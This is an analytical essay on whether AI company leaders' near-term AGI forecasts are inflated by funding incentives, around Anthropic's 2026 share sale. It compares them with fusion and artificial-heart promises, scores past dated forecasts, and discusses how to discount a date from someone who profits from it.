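In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, raised about $94 billion by selling 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). That is several times what the American government spent on fusion between 1973 and 2000, even after adjusting for inflation. Anthropic's leaders, like those of its rivals, have forecast that AI will match or outdo people within a few years. Comparing them with people who made earlier promises about technology helps to show what they gain from such forecasts.

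| Case | Who pays | Does payment depend on the date? | Who checks? | What does a miss cost? | Revenue without the promised end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion, 1970s | Congress | Partly, but fear of energy shortages mattered more | Committees and GAO | Nothing, as budgets rose | None |
| Artificial heart, 1960s | Congress | Little, once the program had begun | Agency staff and advisers, some with a stake | Nothing visible | None |
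| Space Shuttle | Congress | On the flight rate more than the date | White House budget office and GAO | Little money | Some launch fees |
| Cancer research | Congress | Little | Nobody, as a "cure" has no single test | Nothing visible | None |
| Strategic Computing, 1980s | Congress, through DARPA | On named uses and milestones | DARPA's managers | Cuts, mostly to other researchers | None |
| AI companies, 2026 | Investors and customers | Partly, but growth in sales matters more | Auditors for sales, journalists and forecasters for dates | Little so far, but possible lawsuits over a share filing | Yes, in the billions |

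AI companies differ from the older cases mainly in that they already have products to sell. Anthropic told investors that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, more than 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Nobody can sell electricity from a fusion reactor that never breaks even, but people will pay for a useful chatbot even if it never becomes as capable as they are. AI companies therefore have less need to name bold dates than fusion researchers did, and they lose less when a date passes because their customers stay.

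### What AI leaders predict now

Most of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Definitions vary, and each leader is predicting a slightly different milestone.

| Who | What they expect | When | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman's company, OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | By March 2028 | September 2026 |
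| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet | In 6 to 12 months | September 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | In two to three years | October 2026 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI", able to do the mental tasks people typically can | 65 percent chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
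| Elon Musk, SpaceX | AI smarter than any human | By the end of 2026, or in 2027 | January 2026 |

OpenAI published its target itself, and Musk gave his forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Free Press Journal reported Hassabis's forecast, and Digg reported Legg's. Amodei's forecast comes from the Associated Press story *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). It describes a dangerous ability rather than AGI, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

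Altman has been vaguer about AGI itself, announcing in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build it but not naming a year. The company's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic's most precise forecast comes from another co-founder, Jack Clark. In May 2026 he put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

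### How a near date could bring in money

Clark's forecast came three weeks before Anthropic announced a $65 billion funding round that valued it at $965 billion. On 1 June the company filed confidential draft papers for its share sale, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Three days later it published a post arguing that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement. The shares went on sale in November. The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*.

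Lang and Lundholm found that firms start to publish much more about themselves roughly six months before they sell shares, and Clark spoke at almost exactly that point. The timing is weak evidence of a financial motive, though, because AI companies have raised money so often that nearly any forecast would fall shortly before a funding round. Technical news could also explain the timing. Fortune (2026), citing Anthropic's June post, reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The same post urged the whole industry to pause, an odd request for an AI company to make while selling shares.

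Investors may not be paying for AGI at all. An investor who expected Anthropic to become a very large software company could have bought the shares without considering AGI. The technology writer Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, argued that the sale made sense only to someone who believed Anthropic was about to win a race to a godlike superintelligence, which is probably too strong. At the third quarter's rate Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, so investors paid about 22 times annual revenue. That is a high price, but investors have paid such multiples for companies that were growing far more slowly than twelvefold a year.

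Anthropic's spending plans depend on more than its current revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put its commitments at about $800 billion, mostly for computing, or nearly 12 years of revenue at the current rate. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, quoted the company's admission that its investments "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the core of the business plan is to "close the loop", which means having AI build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not manage this. Investors are therefore paying partly for AI that can build better AI, although the plan would work about as well if that arrived in 2029 as in 2027.

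Investors do not always ask AI developers for a date. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a valuation of $30 billion by early 2025 with nothing to sell. Its launch statement called superintelligence "within reach" without saying when it would arrive. This is one company with a famous founder, but it suggests that investors want to hear that the goal is close and will accept a vague idea of how close.

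A near date may also help with hiring. AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares, which are worth more if AGI is coming soon, and many people would like to be involved when it arrives. But a near date can also drive staff away. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the company was gambling with people's lives.

Governments are the third source of support. When President Trump announced Stargate, a huge data center program, in January 2025, the investor Masayoshi Son stood beside him and said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that such promises helped to motivate both Stargate and a bill to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

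### What a near date could cost

A company that tells the public its product may soon be uncontrollable invites government control, a risk fusion researchers did not face when they forecast early success. Anthropic told investors that its risks included regulatory intervention and reputational harm. It was also fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing to allow the military unrestricted lawful use of its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported the company's warning that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ended, and listed nationalization among the political risks.

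How much a near date hurts a developer depends on the prediction. A promise that AI will cure diseases by 2030 causes little trouble, while a warning that AI could take over the internet within a year frightens customers and voters. Someone who wanted only to raise money would presumably give a near date for the benefits and a distant one for the dangers. Amodei has given near dates for both. Frightening claims may also work as advertising, because they make the product sound powerful enough for ordinary business tasks, but there are safer ways to advertise.

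Legal liability is the clearest incentive to be careful. American law makes a company liable to buyers of its shares for important misstatements in the offering document, and they do not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. A 1995 law shields many forecasts by companies already on the stock market, but it does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. A chief executive who gives a hopeful date in an interview runs much less risk, because lawsuits over opinions that the speaker may have sincerely held are hard to win.

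### The share filing and the interviews

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October, is a useful check on what its leaders say elsewhere because it was the most carefully vetted account of the company's prospects that anyone had published. The filing came only weeks after Amodei's warning about the internet.

Amodei had put that danger 6 to 12 months away. In the filing, Anthropic warned of much the same danger, that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", but none of the passages that Ortutay, Nolan and other reporters quoted from the risk section gives a year for it. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) reports that the company also told investors it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress until afterwards. That admission is reasonable,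 but it is hard to reconcile with forecasting such an acceleration to within a few months.

Anthropic's leaders may have believed the date even though the company dropped it from its share filing. Lawyers delete dates from such filings because a missed date invites lawsuits, and they would do so whether or not Amodei meant it. A filing that repeated the warning with its deadline would have been strong evidence that he was sincere, so the omission is evidence that he was not, but only slight evidence. Lang and Lundholm found that ordinary companies were similarly cautious about forecasts before a share sale.

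Some of Anthropic's other publications also give few dates. *When AI builds itself* includes a timeline of how the company's work has changed, which runs from chatbots to autonomous agents and then gives the year for closing the loop as "20XX?". Clark had put odds on 2028. Clark may simply have been giving a personal opinion that the company was not prepared to adopt, but it matters to a forecaster that the company put its name to the undated timeline.

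The filing gives better evidence on whether Anthropic exaggerates danger to sell itself. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the filing's risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. The section is nearly 70,000 words long, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's filing, and refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz, who has followed the company for years, thought it played the danger down quite a lot, mentioning extinction briefly and trying to sound like a normal business. They can both be right, because the warnings are extreme for a share offering but mild for Anthropic. If the company thought that talk of extinction raised its share price, it had good reason to emphasize extinction in the filing, but it did so less than usual.

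### What has come out of the OpenAI lawsuit

Lawsuits are one of the few ways to find out what people estimated in private. Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015, later sued it, and the dispute made many early emails public. The best known are about money and control. In December 2018 Musk wrote to the other founders that OpenAI had no chance of mattering against Google without a dramatic change, adding, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." The email gives no date for AGI, so it can't be compared with Musk's public forecasts. It does show that the people involved privately thought the work needed enormous sums, which is at least consistent with how they later raised money.

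An account given outside court is more awkward for OpenAI. Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise the company on ethics, told the *New Yorker* about presenting a plan to avoid an arms race between AI labs. He recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This is one person's memory of a meeting nine years earlier, and it concerns priorities rather than forecasts. It is much weaker evidence than the admissions of transport planners who told Wachs they had manipulated their figures. No comparable confession about an AGI date is widely known.

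### Scott Alexander's reply to the charge of a plot

The charge that AI companies talk about extinction to raise their share prices became common in the autumn of 2026, as their leaders began calling for a coordinated slowdown. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) called every version of the charge clearly false. He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

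Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something about as bad, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, which is evidence that his warning was sincere.

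Alexander's main example for his second point is Amodei, who debated the risk of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he publicly worried about whether competing AI developers would cooperate on safety.

This is a good answer to the charge that the warnings are insincere, but it only partly supports the near dates because the evidence concerns danger. Someone can believe that AI might destroy humanity and also believe that it will take until 2070. Most of the researchers in the survey could share Amodei's fear while thinking his timetable absurd. A person who is sincere about the danger is somewhat more likely to be sincere about the date, but that sincerity is little evidence that the date is free of optimism bias.

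### Dates from people with less to gain

One test of a developer's forecast is whether they held it before they had a stake in it, and Legg comes closest to passing. He wrote in a December 2009 blog post that for about ten years he had expected roughly human-level AI in 2025, and that his average estimate was 2028. He co-founded DeepMind the following year. His current forecast is very close to the one he gave when he had no company to promote, so he is very unlikely to have arrived at it to win funding.

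In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that it was difficult to say how close machines were to human intelligence, and that the field might be completely off track or one algorithm away. Ten years later he said he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build such machines. By then he had a lot at stake in the answer, but he had also seen a decade of remarkable progress, and the two statements don't show which of these changed his mind.

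Even a date like Legg's needs some discounting because of selection. Someone who expected AGI in 2100 had little reason to found a company to build it, so the people running AI companies come from those who always expected it early, just as the winner of a contract comes from those who estimated low. Even if everyone at these companies is honest, their dates could be too early on average. They could also be right, since the people who saw the technology coming had the best reason to work on it.

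People who left the companies have not moved to later dates. After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI overtakes its human developers during 2027, as early as most company leaders were predicting. If financial interest were the main reason for their dates, a researcher who left should have been freer to name a later one. But people who quit in alarm are a selected group, because researchers who leave after deciding that AGI is far away seldom make the news. A financial stake also evidently does not lead everyone to the same opinion, since Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried about extinction.

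Academics have given much later dates. In a 2023 round of the survey that Alexander cites, earlier than the one he uses, researchers collectively gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. That is a stricter definition than most of the companies use, which accounts for some of the gap. In another survey in early 2025, 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies.

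The company dates look early compared with the estimates of academics, who have a smaller stake in the answer. But the academics' estimate moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared and they gained no obvious financial interest. Both surveys also predate the rapid progress of 2026, so they are no longer much of a guide to what disinterested experts think. Academics have interests too, though smaller ones. A researcher who has spent 20 years on a rival method has some reason to believe that the companies' method will stall.

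### Google DeepMind and its rich parent

Google DeepMind is a natural comparison because its parent company earns huge profits from advertising and does not have to win over investors to survive. If seeking funding leads developers to name near dates, DeepMind's leaders should name later dates than the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI do.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used to give later dates than the companies that depend on investors. In March 2025 he expected AI that could match people at any task in five to ten years, while others in the industry were talking about as little as two. By October 2026 his forecast was two to three years, which moved the date from between 2030 and 2035 to 2028 or 2029. His change mostly closed the gap, which suggests that he found the evidence persuasive, or that rivalry among the companies affects everyone in them.

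DeepMind is also a weaker comparison than it used to be. In June 2026 Google announced that it would raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion, so DeepMind's leaders now have some of the same reasons to sound confident. DeepMind also competes with other developers for staff. Yet Legg and Hassabis, who work there under the same incentives, gave dates several years apart in 2025. Some of the difference came from definitions, because Legg's minimal AGI only has to do what people typically can. Personal judgment and the choice of definition seem to have mattered at least as much as the source of funding.

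The funding incentive probably has some effect on the dates named by the companies that most need money. The pattern in 2025 fits this, and studies of grant applicants and company managers make such an effect likely in general. But the effect looks too small to explain why people at well-funded companies, people with no company and people who have given up their shares have all named dates within a few years of one another.

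### The critics' case without a plot

Alexander was answering people who think the companies are lying, but the more serious critics do not need to claim that. Hanna and Bender argue that AGI has no precise meaning, and that its definitions tend to suit the organizations that offer them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said he does not have a pithy definition. A company can attach a date to such a term, take the investment and decide later what the term meant, all without lying or getting caught. Hanna and Bender also argue that talk of AGI makes a program that predicts words look like an answer to homelessness or climate change, and draws money and attention away from solutions that already exist.

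The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of AGI is useful to developers for as long as it stays on the horizon. It keeps money flowing into data centers and makes AI seem inevitable, since another company will build AGI if this one does not. That gives governments an excuse to leave the companies alone. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) calls this "deep hype". Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but a promise to transform civilization at some unspecified time is almost impossible to check, so investors can go on believing in it for decades.

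This argument fits much of the record. It explains why Safe Superintelligence could raise money without giving a year, and why Son could say "very, very soon" to general applause. It also fits the war on cancer, since there was no single test for a cure either.

The critics' explanation fits leaders who avoid naming a year much better than those who name one with a definition and a probability. If vagueness keeps the money coming, then Legg's "65 percent before 2028" is a mistake, because in January 2028 anyone will be able to look at the state of AI and argue about whether he was right. The AI Now Institute also writes that companies constantly claim AGI is months or weeks away, but of the forecasts above, only Musk's comes close to that.

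The institute's comparison of the present boom with Strategic Computing has a similar weakness, because DARPA had no customers and the AI companies have many. Hanna and Bender wrote in June 2025 that the systems of the time were word predictors that people were mistaking for something more. Since then, those systems have taken over most of the programming at one of the leading companies and brought in billions of dollars a month, which is hard to attribute to mystique.

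The critics' strongest argument is about definitions. Of the definitions of AGI that Hanna and Bender mention, the easiest to check comes from a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which defined it as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. A company could meet that definition by selling a lot of software that was still worse than people at many things.

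## How AI company leaders' dated forecasts have turned out

Some of the near dates that AI company leaders named, for whatever reason, have now passed. Their forecasts were usually too early, so far by months more often than by years. Most outside forecasters named dates that were too late over the same period, and on one question the typical AI researcher's forecast was 28 years too late.

### Amodei and 90 percent of the code

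On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. The latest date for the first forecast was 10 September 2025. He gave the second only as a possibility, though people often repeat it without the "may".

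Amodei did not say whose code he meant. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, took him to mean Anthropic's own, which it considered the charitable reading. Drawing on public remarks and private conversations with employees, Redwood estimated that seven months after the forecast Claude was writing about half of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. Including scripts that are run once and thrown away would have brought the share closer to 90 percent.

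Around the same time, Amodei told Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, an answer that journalists reported. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams".

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, had said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's own count for May was lower. The company first officially reported a figure above 90 percent in its share filing, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

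| Date | Months after the forecast | Source of the figure | Claude's share of Anthropic's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | | Anthropic | Low single digits, in merged lines |
| September 2025 | 6 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" |
| October 2025 | 7 | Redwood Research | About 50%, in merged lines |
| January 2026 | 10 | Cherny | "Pretty much 100%" |
| May 2026 | 14 | Anthropic | Over 80%, in merged lines |
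| September 2026 | 18 | Anthropic's share filing | Over 90% of contributions |

The forecast had therefore come true at Anthropic after 18 months, three times the six months Amodei had allowed at the latest. It may have come true some months sooner because, according to Anthropic, its May count missed some of Claude's lines and counted automatically generated files as human-written.

Anthropic's leaders gave higher figures when speaking off the cuff than the company's documents did. Anthropic says its leaders were including scripts and experimental code. That is a legitimate way to count, but it also makes the forecast look best, and listeners could not check it. Bias tends to be greatest when listeners cannot check a forecast, as Rogers and Stocken found with earnings forecasts.

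Redwood's analyst also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. Amodei's range of three to six months implies roughly a 35 percent chance of taking longer than six. The analyst had expected a miss, and estimated that a formal forecast saying so would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning it would have given the actual outcome somewhat more than twice the probability that Amodei did. That is fairly weak evidence from a single forecast. The analyst was more worried that Amodei had not clearly admitted the error.

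AI's share of new code can also overstate how much of programmers' work it has taken over. A year after the forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) guessed that AI might well be writing 90 percent of all new code worldwide, but observed that much of it was for software nobody would otherwise have written. If programmers still write 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 lines of new programs, AI writes 90 percent of the code without taking over any of the programmers' work.

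Faster coding also leaves the rest of an engineer's job as slow as before. If writing code takes up 40 percent of the job, a tool that writes it instantly makes the engineer only about 1.7 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic ran into it when people could not review code as quickly as Claude produced it. Its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August the company did not think AI had even doubled the speed of its research. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported a similar gap between writing code and running the research.

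### Musk's moving date

In April 2024 Elon Musk told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that there would be AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Morris (2024) noted in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* that this was earlier than Musk's previous forecasts. The next day the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, challenged the date in an open letter. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus reported that an investor had raised the proposed bet to $10 million, and asked whether Musk would accept. Musk did not publicly do so. The bet was too small for one of the world's richest people to show whether he believed his forecast, so his silence is weak evidence about his sincerity.

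No such system existed by the end of 2025. jessicata, a blogger who scores AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, judged the forecast "mostly false" but hard to evaluate, because AI's abilities are uneven. A system can beat any mathematician at one kind of problem and fail at something a ten-year-old can do.

Musk had already changed his forecast. In 2025 he said that "digital superintelligence" might arrive that year and would come the next year "for sure". At Davos in January 2026 he gave the date as the end of 2026 or 2027. The Free Press Journal reported that in August 2026 he expected AI to surpass people at every purely digital task by the end of 2027. Over 28 months his deadline had moved back by 24 months, so the predicted wait shrank only from about 21 months to 16.

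This resembles the joke about fusion, but the comparison is partly unfair because AI improved enormously while Musk kept pushing back his date. The August forecast is also easier to check than the first one because it covers named fields, such as legal work, accounting and customer support, and leaves out anything that involves physical objects.

### Targets the companies set themselves

In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. That September it announced, in *Research acceleration*, that it had succeeded. This is the clearest case of a leading AI company meeting a near-term deadline, but OpenAI both defined the goal and judged the result.

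In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Managers could disagree about whether that record is good enough for an intern. Helion's promise of "initial operations" by 2028 is similarly open to interpretation.

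A more important forecast, which Anthropic made in 2025, is coming due now. The company expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with "intellectual capabilities matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". The systems would also work on complex tasks for days or weeks, use any software that a person can, and interact with the physical world. A commenter on jessicata's list pointed out that this could mean doing only what a laureate could do in days or weeks, whereas the discoveries that win Nobel Prizes take years. If the two sides cannot agree on the meaning before the deadline, they are unlikely to agree afterwards. AI has arguably reached the standard in parts of mathematics, but not in most disciplines, and in September Claude led only about a quarter of the research at Anthropic.

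Companies have also underestimated progress. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. In September 2026 its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for generations and carried a million-dollar prize.

### Forecasters outside the companies

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared the predictions of several groups with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggested as a rule of thumb that whatever they said would take six months would take six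 to 18. Amodei's forecast about code falls at the slow end of that range.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
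| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

The last row comes from the December 2024 round of the survey of AI researchers, which more than 1,000 people with papers at leading conferences answered. Their median estimate was about 29 years, and the solution took 21 months. A few people had come closer. Aidan McLau, who works in AI, gave a 60 percent chance that one particular series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. jessicata lists this forecast as "False", though it was off by about nine months. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive,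 forecast the progress in mathematics. Marcus, who was right about Musk's date, wrongly called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

The researchers' miss on mathematics also weakens the comparison that makes the companies' AGI dates look hasty, because the later AGI dates came from an earlier round of the same survey. Researchers whose forecasts for mathematics were decades too late may be too late about other things. Their other forecasts may also be about right, because a computer can check a proof and there is no similar check for most human work.

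AI companies show revenue projections to private investors but seldom publish them, so outsiders can't easily judge their accuracy. Actual revenue has beaten most public forecasts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and reached $11.5 billion in one quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz described the next quarter's growth of 45 percent as disappointing, although at that rate revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. Todd's own estimate of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, however, looks too high.

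Todd has a stake in finding that company hype was roughly accurate, because in March 2025 he argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility and critics accused him of believing that hype. But he published his own misses, and he also found that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

Forecasters did better in 2025 than in 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts for several 2025 benchmarks with the results. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 percent and the best score was 40.7 percent. On a test of simple computer use, the median was 60 percent and the best score was 72.6 percent. The forecasters were badly wrong only on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 points too low. Much of the underestimation Todd found therefore comes from 2026.

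### Why the scorecards disagree

Others who have scored AI forecasts reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Todd's. Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata evaluated overestimated AI. As of August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among five settled forecasts. The success was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. All three forecasts by company leaders missed: Amodei's on code, Musk's on superhuman AI and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

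Some of the disagreement comes from how each scorer picked the forecasts. The Ledger collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and jessicata calls her list a convenience sample of specific, near-term ones. She notes that people who make striking predictions about next year tend to expect a lot from AI. Todd relied heavily on panels whose members had to give a number even if they expected nothing striking.

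The scorers also treat lateness differently. The Ledger permanently counts Amodei's forecast as a miss, while Todd's rule counts it as having come true about a year late. Todd's description is more useful to a company planning its hiring, but someone deciding whether to trust Amodei's word might prefer the Ledger's.

The fourth miss listed in the Ledger depends on the scoring criterion. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training them. The Ledger marked this wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023. That increase refutes his advice about training, but it does not test his forecast that software would read scans better than people.

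Forecasts that have not come true yet also complicate any rule based on how late forecasts are. Suppose a leader makes five forecasts, each for six months ahead. Three come true after 6, 12 and 18 months, and two are still unmet after 24. The three that came true took a year on average, a schedule ratio of 2. Counting the other two at 24 months, the least they can take, raises the average to 16.8 months and the ratio to 2.8. The true figure could be much higher, so leaving out unmet forecasts makes leaders look more accurate than they are. Musk's 2024 forecast, for example, can still fall within Todd's range if it comes true by the middle of 2029, but if it never does, there is no clear way to include it in the average.

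There are also very few forecasts to score, and they are not independent. They all fell in one period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who habitually predicted fast progress would have looked right. Todd blamed his own early errors partly on expecting the faster trend that began in 2024 to fade. If it had faded, the superforecasters would have looked more accurate than the company leaders, even if everyone had reasoned in the same way.

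A fairer test would compare company leaders' forecasts with a simple rule that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* applied that test to a large 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally well, and individuals in neither group beat the trend rule, or even a rule that nothing would change. Those rules were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Nobody seems to have run the same test on AI company leaders, so their good record on short-term progress may reflect only a willingness to believe that the trend would continue.

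### From benchmarks to AGI

The forecasts that scorers can judge right or wrong are mostly about test scores, revenue and lines of code, which are easy to define and measure. AI also does best on tasks that are easy to define, because developers can train a system on anything they can score. A record of these forecasts therefore probably makes progress look faster than it is across human work as a whole.

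Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog, published ten forecasts in January 2026 about what AI would do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, its author gave an easier task an 80 percent chance of success and a harder one a 20 percent chance. By mid-August, AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than the author had expected, but very unevenly. Several systems had achieved a perfect score at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and another had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours of play. But the author could find no clear example of an AI organizing a child's birthday party from start to finish, and considered a wedding for 100 guests far out of reach.

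Most definitions of AGI require everyday tasks as well as proving theorems. Leaders who forecast mathematics and programming well could still be wrong about office work or laboratory science, much as Sidney Farber's success with leukemia was a poor guide to the common cancers. But AI systems have repeatedly acquired abilities that informed people thought would need a new idea, and the same general methods have produced most of them. Cancer drugs had no such history in 1969, so the comparison is far from exact. Success in mathematics is therefore some evidence about AGI, but it is much stronger evidence about the next mathematics benchmark.

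AI leaders also appear to have a much better record than those who promised fusion reactors and artificial hearts. Amodei's 90 percent forecast came true at his own company about a year late, whereas the artificial heart took at least seven times as long as planned and fusion energy missed its 1980 target by decades. One reason is that an AI company learns within months whether its latest model works, and it has had all the money it needed. Another is that AI leaders have not been making dated forecasts long enough to miss by decades. Musk's date for AI smarter than any person passed less than a year ago, and at the end of 1981 the 1971 fusion forecast was also only about a year overdue.

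## How to discount a date given by someone who profits from it

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities was two to three years away. Hassabis sees research that outsiders do not, so his forecast is useful evidence. But an early date helps Google DeepMind attract staff and money. A forecaster can lengthen the timeline by as much as similar forecasts have run late, consider how likely Hassabis would have been to give the same date if it were wrong, or estimate his bias and correct for it.

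### Stretching the date

The simplest correction is to multiply the promised time by the ratio of actual to promised time in earlier forecasts. According to Todd, what AI company leaders expected in six months has tended to take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. Two years then becomes two to six, and three years becomes three to nine. This gives a range of late 2028 to late 2035 for Hassabis's forecast.

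The ratio of actual to predicted time in a leader's six-month forecasts may not hold for longer ones. Suppose a leader thinks some AI ability doubles every four months and expects it to reach a goal in six months, or one and a half doublings, but it takes 18 months. If the leader misjudged the pace and each doubling really takes a year, the same leader's two-year forecast, which assumes six doublings, will take six years, and the ratio is still 3. If the leader had the pace right but the goal took three more doublings than expected, and the two-year goal also needs three more, it will take three years, and the ratio is only 1.5.

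The ratio could also be larger for longer forecasts. A six-month forecast usually concerns work that has already begun, using methods the developers already have, while a longer one may depend on a discovery not yet made. The artificial heart ran so late largely because nobody understood how blood reacts to plastic, and its planners could not have foreseen that problem from their record at building pumps.

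### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg recommends a more careful version, called reference class forecasting, which grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The planner chooses a set of similar past projects, finds out how far each one missed its estimate, and then decides where in that spread the new project belongs. The planner looks at the details of the new plan last, because they make it look easy.

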